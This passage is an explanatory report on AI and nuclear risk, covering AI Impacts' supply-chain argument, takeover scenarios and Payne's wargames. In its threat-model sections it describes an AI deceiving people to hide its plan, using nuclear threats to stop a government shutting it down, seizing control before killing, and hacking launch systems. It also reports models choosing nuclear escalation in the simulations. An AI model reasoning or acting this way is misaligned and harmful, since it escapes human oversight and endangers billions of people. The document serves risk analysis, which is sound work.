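- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover its plan in time
- the ability to keep working with no humans to maintain it

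The last is necessary because the first attack would leave survivors, and the AI would have to keep killing them after society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build one with all of them, perhaps without meaning to.

The report also acknowledges that an attacker might combine nuclear weapons with other methods, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. Its finding is therefore strongest for a nuclear attack alone.

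### Why a nuclear war would hurt the AI

The fourth capability is the basis of an argument that an AI would avoid nuclear war for its own sake. It has four steps:

1. An AI with long-term goals has to keep running, or leave behind something that will pursue the same goals.
2. To keep running, it needs electricity, working chips and people to maintain both.
3. A large nuclear war would destroy much of the electricity supply and the chip industry and kill many of the people.
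4. The AI would therefore avoid such a war until it could do without people.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, makes the most detailed case for the second step in a blog post responding to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone in today's world would probably doom itself too.

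People run the power stations that supply data centres, and they make and install replacements for parts that break. AI Impacts estimates that GPUs, the processors used for AI, last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few important companies at each stage. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips. Much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten. Engineers learn it by working with other engineers, and rival companies have struggled to copy it.

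A rough calculation shows how long the AI would have. If chips fail at random and last L years on average, the share still working after t years is

S = e^(−t/L)

If chips lasted six years on average, a data centre that started with 100,000 would have about 19,000 still working after ten years and fewer than 700 after thirty. The real decline might be slower, because companies often replace chips with better ones well before they fail. If the average chip lasted twenty years, about 22,000 would still work after thirty. Either way, the AI would have decades at most to start making new chips.

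The war could cause this damage without killing everyone. In the worst nuclear winter that Xia and colleagues modelled, over a billion people survive, but most would be busy finding food. A chip factory in an undamaged country would still run short of chemicals, spare parts and electricity if world trade stopped.

### Hardware that outlasts the war

An AI might prepare for the war by putting a few hundred servers in a remote part of the southern hemisphere, far from any target, and shielding them against an electromagnetic pulse.

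An AI would not need much power to survive. A server with eight AI chips uses about 10 kilowatts and can run a copy of many of today's large models. Solar panels produce about 30 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so one server would need about 330 square metres of panels, plus batteries. If 150 million tonnes of soot blocked three-quarters or more of the sunlight, the server would need about 1,500 square metres, roughly a fifth of a football pitch.

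But without people or robots, such an AI could not clean its panels or replace a failed pump, and it would eventually stop. An AI could also leave copies of itself on disks for survivors to run one day. However, disks and tapes usually become unreadable after a few decades, and survivors might take longer than that to rebuild the necessary computers. They would also have little reason to restart the AI if they knew what it had done.

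### What it would take to replace people

To survive without humans, an AI would need machines that could mine metals, generate electricity, repair equipment and build more machines. Chip factories would be the hardest part. An AI would be wiser to build these machines before starting a nuclear war, because the war would destroy many of the factories it needed to make them. In the *Terminator* films, the military computer Skynet starts the war first and builds its army of robots afterwards.

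A smaller start might be enough. A few robots could salvage parts from the ruins, build more robots and gradually restore some industry. The AI could also use slow and expensive ways of making chips that no company would use today, because no competitor could undercut it. But salvaged machines would wear out too, and while there were only a few robots, one accident could end the project. A commenter on the AI Impacts post complains that it overstates the difficulties because it contains no serious discussion of how an AI would try to solve them. The complaint is fair, but the commenter agrees that an AI would need people for some length of time.

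AI Impacts replies that an AI could not be confident that it could run the whole supply chain until it had tried. AI Impacts also thinks people could notice an AI making its own chips much more easily than they could tell whether an AI was lying about its goals. An AI might instead persuade or force the right engineers to help until it had learned their skills, but AI Impacts thinks this would be harder than controlling a small group in one place, because the engineers work for many companies in many countries.

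The weakest part of this reply is the assumption that the AI would have to hide the work. Companies would buy robots that could run a warehouse, a power station or a chip factory for less than people can. If they kept doing so, machines might eventually maintain most of the AI's supply chain, openly and with public approval. The AI's dependence on people gives real protection today, but that protection will weaken as automation spreads, and there may be no obvious moment when it ends.

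### An AI that does not mind dying

The argument fails at its first step if the AI has no long-term goals. AI Impacts accepts this but points out that such an AI would also have less reason to seek power or kill everyone. It compares the remaining danger to murder-suicide, which some people do commit.

An AI might start a war that was bound to destroy it if a person who wanted everyone dead gave it that task, or if it pursued a short-term goal without considering what happened afterwards. It might also expect its operators to shut it down or replace it soon, and so have little to lose by gambling, even if it cared a great deal about the future.

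But an AI destroyed in the war could not hunt for survivors, and some of them would probably live through the fallout and famine described in earlier sections. An AI that did not mind being destroyed could still kill billions of people, but it would lack the fourth of the capabilities that the RAND team thinks necessary for extinction.

### An AI that takes control first

The Existential Risk Observatory argues that the RAND team looked at the wrong kind of attack. Those who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule, but use enough force to make resistance seem hopeless. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered. By this reckoning, Germany took control by killing about 0.01 per cent of the population. Once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means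 and over any length of time.

The percentage is misleading because German troops had been fighting their way into the country for four days before the bombing, Germany threatened to destroy more cities, and the Dutch had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But the argument does not depend on the percentage, since conquerors have often ruled far more people than they killed.

A commenter on the post objected that taking control would not make it any easier for an AI to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons. Someone defending the post replied that a ruler can order some of the population to make weapons and use them against the rest, and that the AI would not need to hurry because it might have billions of years.

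The commenter is right about today's warheads, but an AI that controlled the world's industry could build more. Szilard's cobalt bomb would need about 41,000 megatons, more than an attacker could assemble in secret. A world government run by an AI could build it openly over a few decades and tell the workers it was for something else. But it would have little reason to, because it could withhold food or prevent people from having children without contaminating the land or endangering its own machines.

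The RAND team's calculations therefore show only that an AI could not kill everyone quickly with today's nuclear weapons, not that humanity would survive losing control to it.

### Four questions about AI and nuclear weapons

Debates about AI and nuclear weapons often confuse four different questions: whether an AI would need nuclear weapons to kill everyone, whether it might use them for threats or against rivals, whether it might use them because they already exist, and whether AI makes war between states more likely.

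An AI that could kill everyone would probably not need nuclear weapons. The RAND team judged some non-nuclear routes to extinction more plausible than the nuclear one.

Nuclear weapons would be much more useful to an AI for making threats. A few missiles would be enough to threaten a government that was about to shut the AI down. The threat would be easier to believe than the one Kahn imagined, because destroying one or two cities would not destroy everything the AI depended on. However, the government might retaliate against the AI's data centres, and large data centres are hard to hide.

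Other countries' nuclear weapons would also make it harder for an AI, or a state with the best AI, to dominate the world. According to Rodriguez's summary of a podcast interview with two researchers, a state with a huge lead in AI could not coerce an opponent that could still retaliate with a devastating nuclear strike. AI might help the state find and target the opponent's weapons, but it could not rehearse the attack on the real targets, so it could never be sure of destroying them all. Better targeting would not help against a command bunker 700 metres underground. A cyberattack on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons might work better, but the attacker could not test that in advance either.

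An AI might also use nuclear weapons to weaken its opponents simply because they are available, even if building thousands of warheads for that purpose would be a strange plan. Nine states have already built nuclear weapons, and Russia and the United States keep many of theirs on high alert. An AI would only have to gain access to them or trick someone into using them. Vermeer does not expect nuclear weapons to cause extinction, but in Scientific American he recommends reducing their number.

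Whether AI makes war between states more likely is a separate question, because such a war would not require an AI that wanted to harm anyone. Leaders could start one because they trusted bad advice, misjudged an enemy or had too little time to think.

### The King's College London simulations

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave in a nuclear crisis. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers, loosely modelled on the Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games in all.

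In each turn, both players first assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. They then announced an intention and privately chose an action that did not have to match it. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number for scoring, up to 1,000, but showed the models only descriptions. Both sides moved at once, so neither could respond to the other's action until the next turn. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player was told it was an accident.

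The table shows how far each model went. Each played 14 times, counting its game against itself twice. The counts come from the percentages Payne reports.

| Model | Made nuclear signals | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
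| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Tactical weapons are for use against military forces on or near the battlefield, while strategic strikes hit an enemy's homeland. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, it chose a less extreme step, which a simulated accident then escalated to all-out war. One of those steps was already a campaign of several nuclear strikes, which the model called "controlled but decisive".

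Many reports of the study said that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Payne also gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, which is much less serious than using the weapons. The figures could both be right, because 32 of the 42 sides used tactical weapons, which means that at least one side used them in 16 to 21 of the 21 games. Twenty games would be 95 per cent. Neither figure means that the models chose to destroy each other's cities in 95 per cent of the games.

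GPT-5.2 lost all four games it played against the other models without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. With a deadline, the highest point it typically reached on the scale rose from 175, which is nuclear posturing, to 900, which is beyond a threat of strategic strikes. Payne warns that tests under one kind of time pressure may therefore miss dangerous behaviour under another. However, the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have caused part of the change.

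Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down. The other side reduced its aggression after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved concessions, even when it was losing badly.

These results are a reason not to let such models advise on a nuclear crisis without much more testing, but they are weaker evidence about what the models would do with real weapons. The models were playing a game that they could win by taking territory, and nobody would die if they lost. Payne's instructions also pushed them towards boldness. He told them that one of the two leaders was unpredictable and, in some scenarios, that the chance to act might not come again. When Gemini describes its unpredictability as a tool, or Claude argues that it must act before the chance passes, they are partly repeating what he told them.

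The tournament also had no human players, so it can't show that people would have been more careful under the same rules. But Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

### Singer's reply

The strategist Peter W. Singer responded in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, June 2026). He thinks studies like Payne's draw attention to the wrong danger, because no government is likely to let a machine decide whether to launch.

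Some of his reasons are technical. An enemy could try to fool the system with false data, and there are no past nuclear wars between armed opponents to train it on. There are also legal and diplomatic barriers. A US law for the 2025 financial year calls for keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions, and in late 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have authority to launch.

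Singer's main argument is political. Elected leaders do not ask a machine whom to appoint to a court, so he does not expect them to let one make the most important decision of their lives, whether to use nuclear weapons. Dictators are even less willing to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. He cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions. Armed forces mainly want AI to find and strike moving targets quickly and repeatedly, whereas most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance.

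In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to order retaliation if a nuclear attack killed its leaders. The designers considered making it fully automatic but left the final decision to officers in a bunker. That supports Singer's view that governments want a person in charge, but it also shows that fear of a surprise attack can tempt them to automate much of the process.

His argument is less convincing about AI's role in advising leaders. Leaders could make the final decision but still depend on intelligence reports and lists of options that AI had helped to prepare. Payne's study is relevant to that situation even if AI never gives the order. Singer's argument also does little to rule out an AI breaking into the control systems, since such an AI would not need a leader's permission.

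Singer believes AI is already making nuclear war more likely in three other ways. Governments are racing to build better AI because they think the winner might gain a permanent advantage. A country with far fewer nuclear warheads than its rival can still deter an attack, but leaders may fear that even a small gap in AI would leave them helpless.

AI can also lead nuclear powers to misjudge each other. Fake images have already fooled some of their leaders, and nobody can count an enemy's AI capabilities the way they can count its missiles. A 2018 RAND paper argued that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what rivals believe it can do as on what it can actually do. For example, finding and targeting every enemy launcher is extremely difficult, but a government that thinks its rival is close to doing so might panic and attack first.

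The third way is by shortening the time leaders have to decide. Singer says they have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to confirm a nuclear attack and choose a response. Hypersonic gliders, which use AI to manoeuvre around defences, could cut that to less than ten. He probably overstates the change. Satellites can still detect the rocket that launches a glider, although they cannot show where the glider will land. Missiles fired from submarines close to the coast could already arrive in about ten minutes during the Cold War.

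Singer wants governments to limit hypersonic weapons, teach their leaders more about AI and reduce the pressure to race. He dismisses efforts to keep AI away from nuclear weapons as purely symbolic. But governments that already intend to let only people order a launch would give up almost nothing by making that a rule, and the rule would still be useful if a frightened government later changed its mind.
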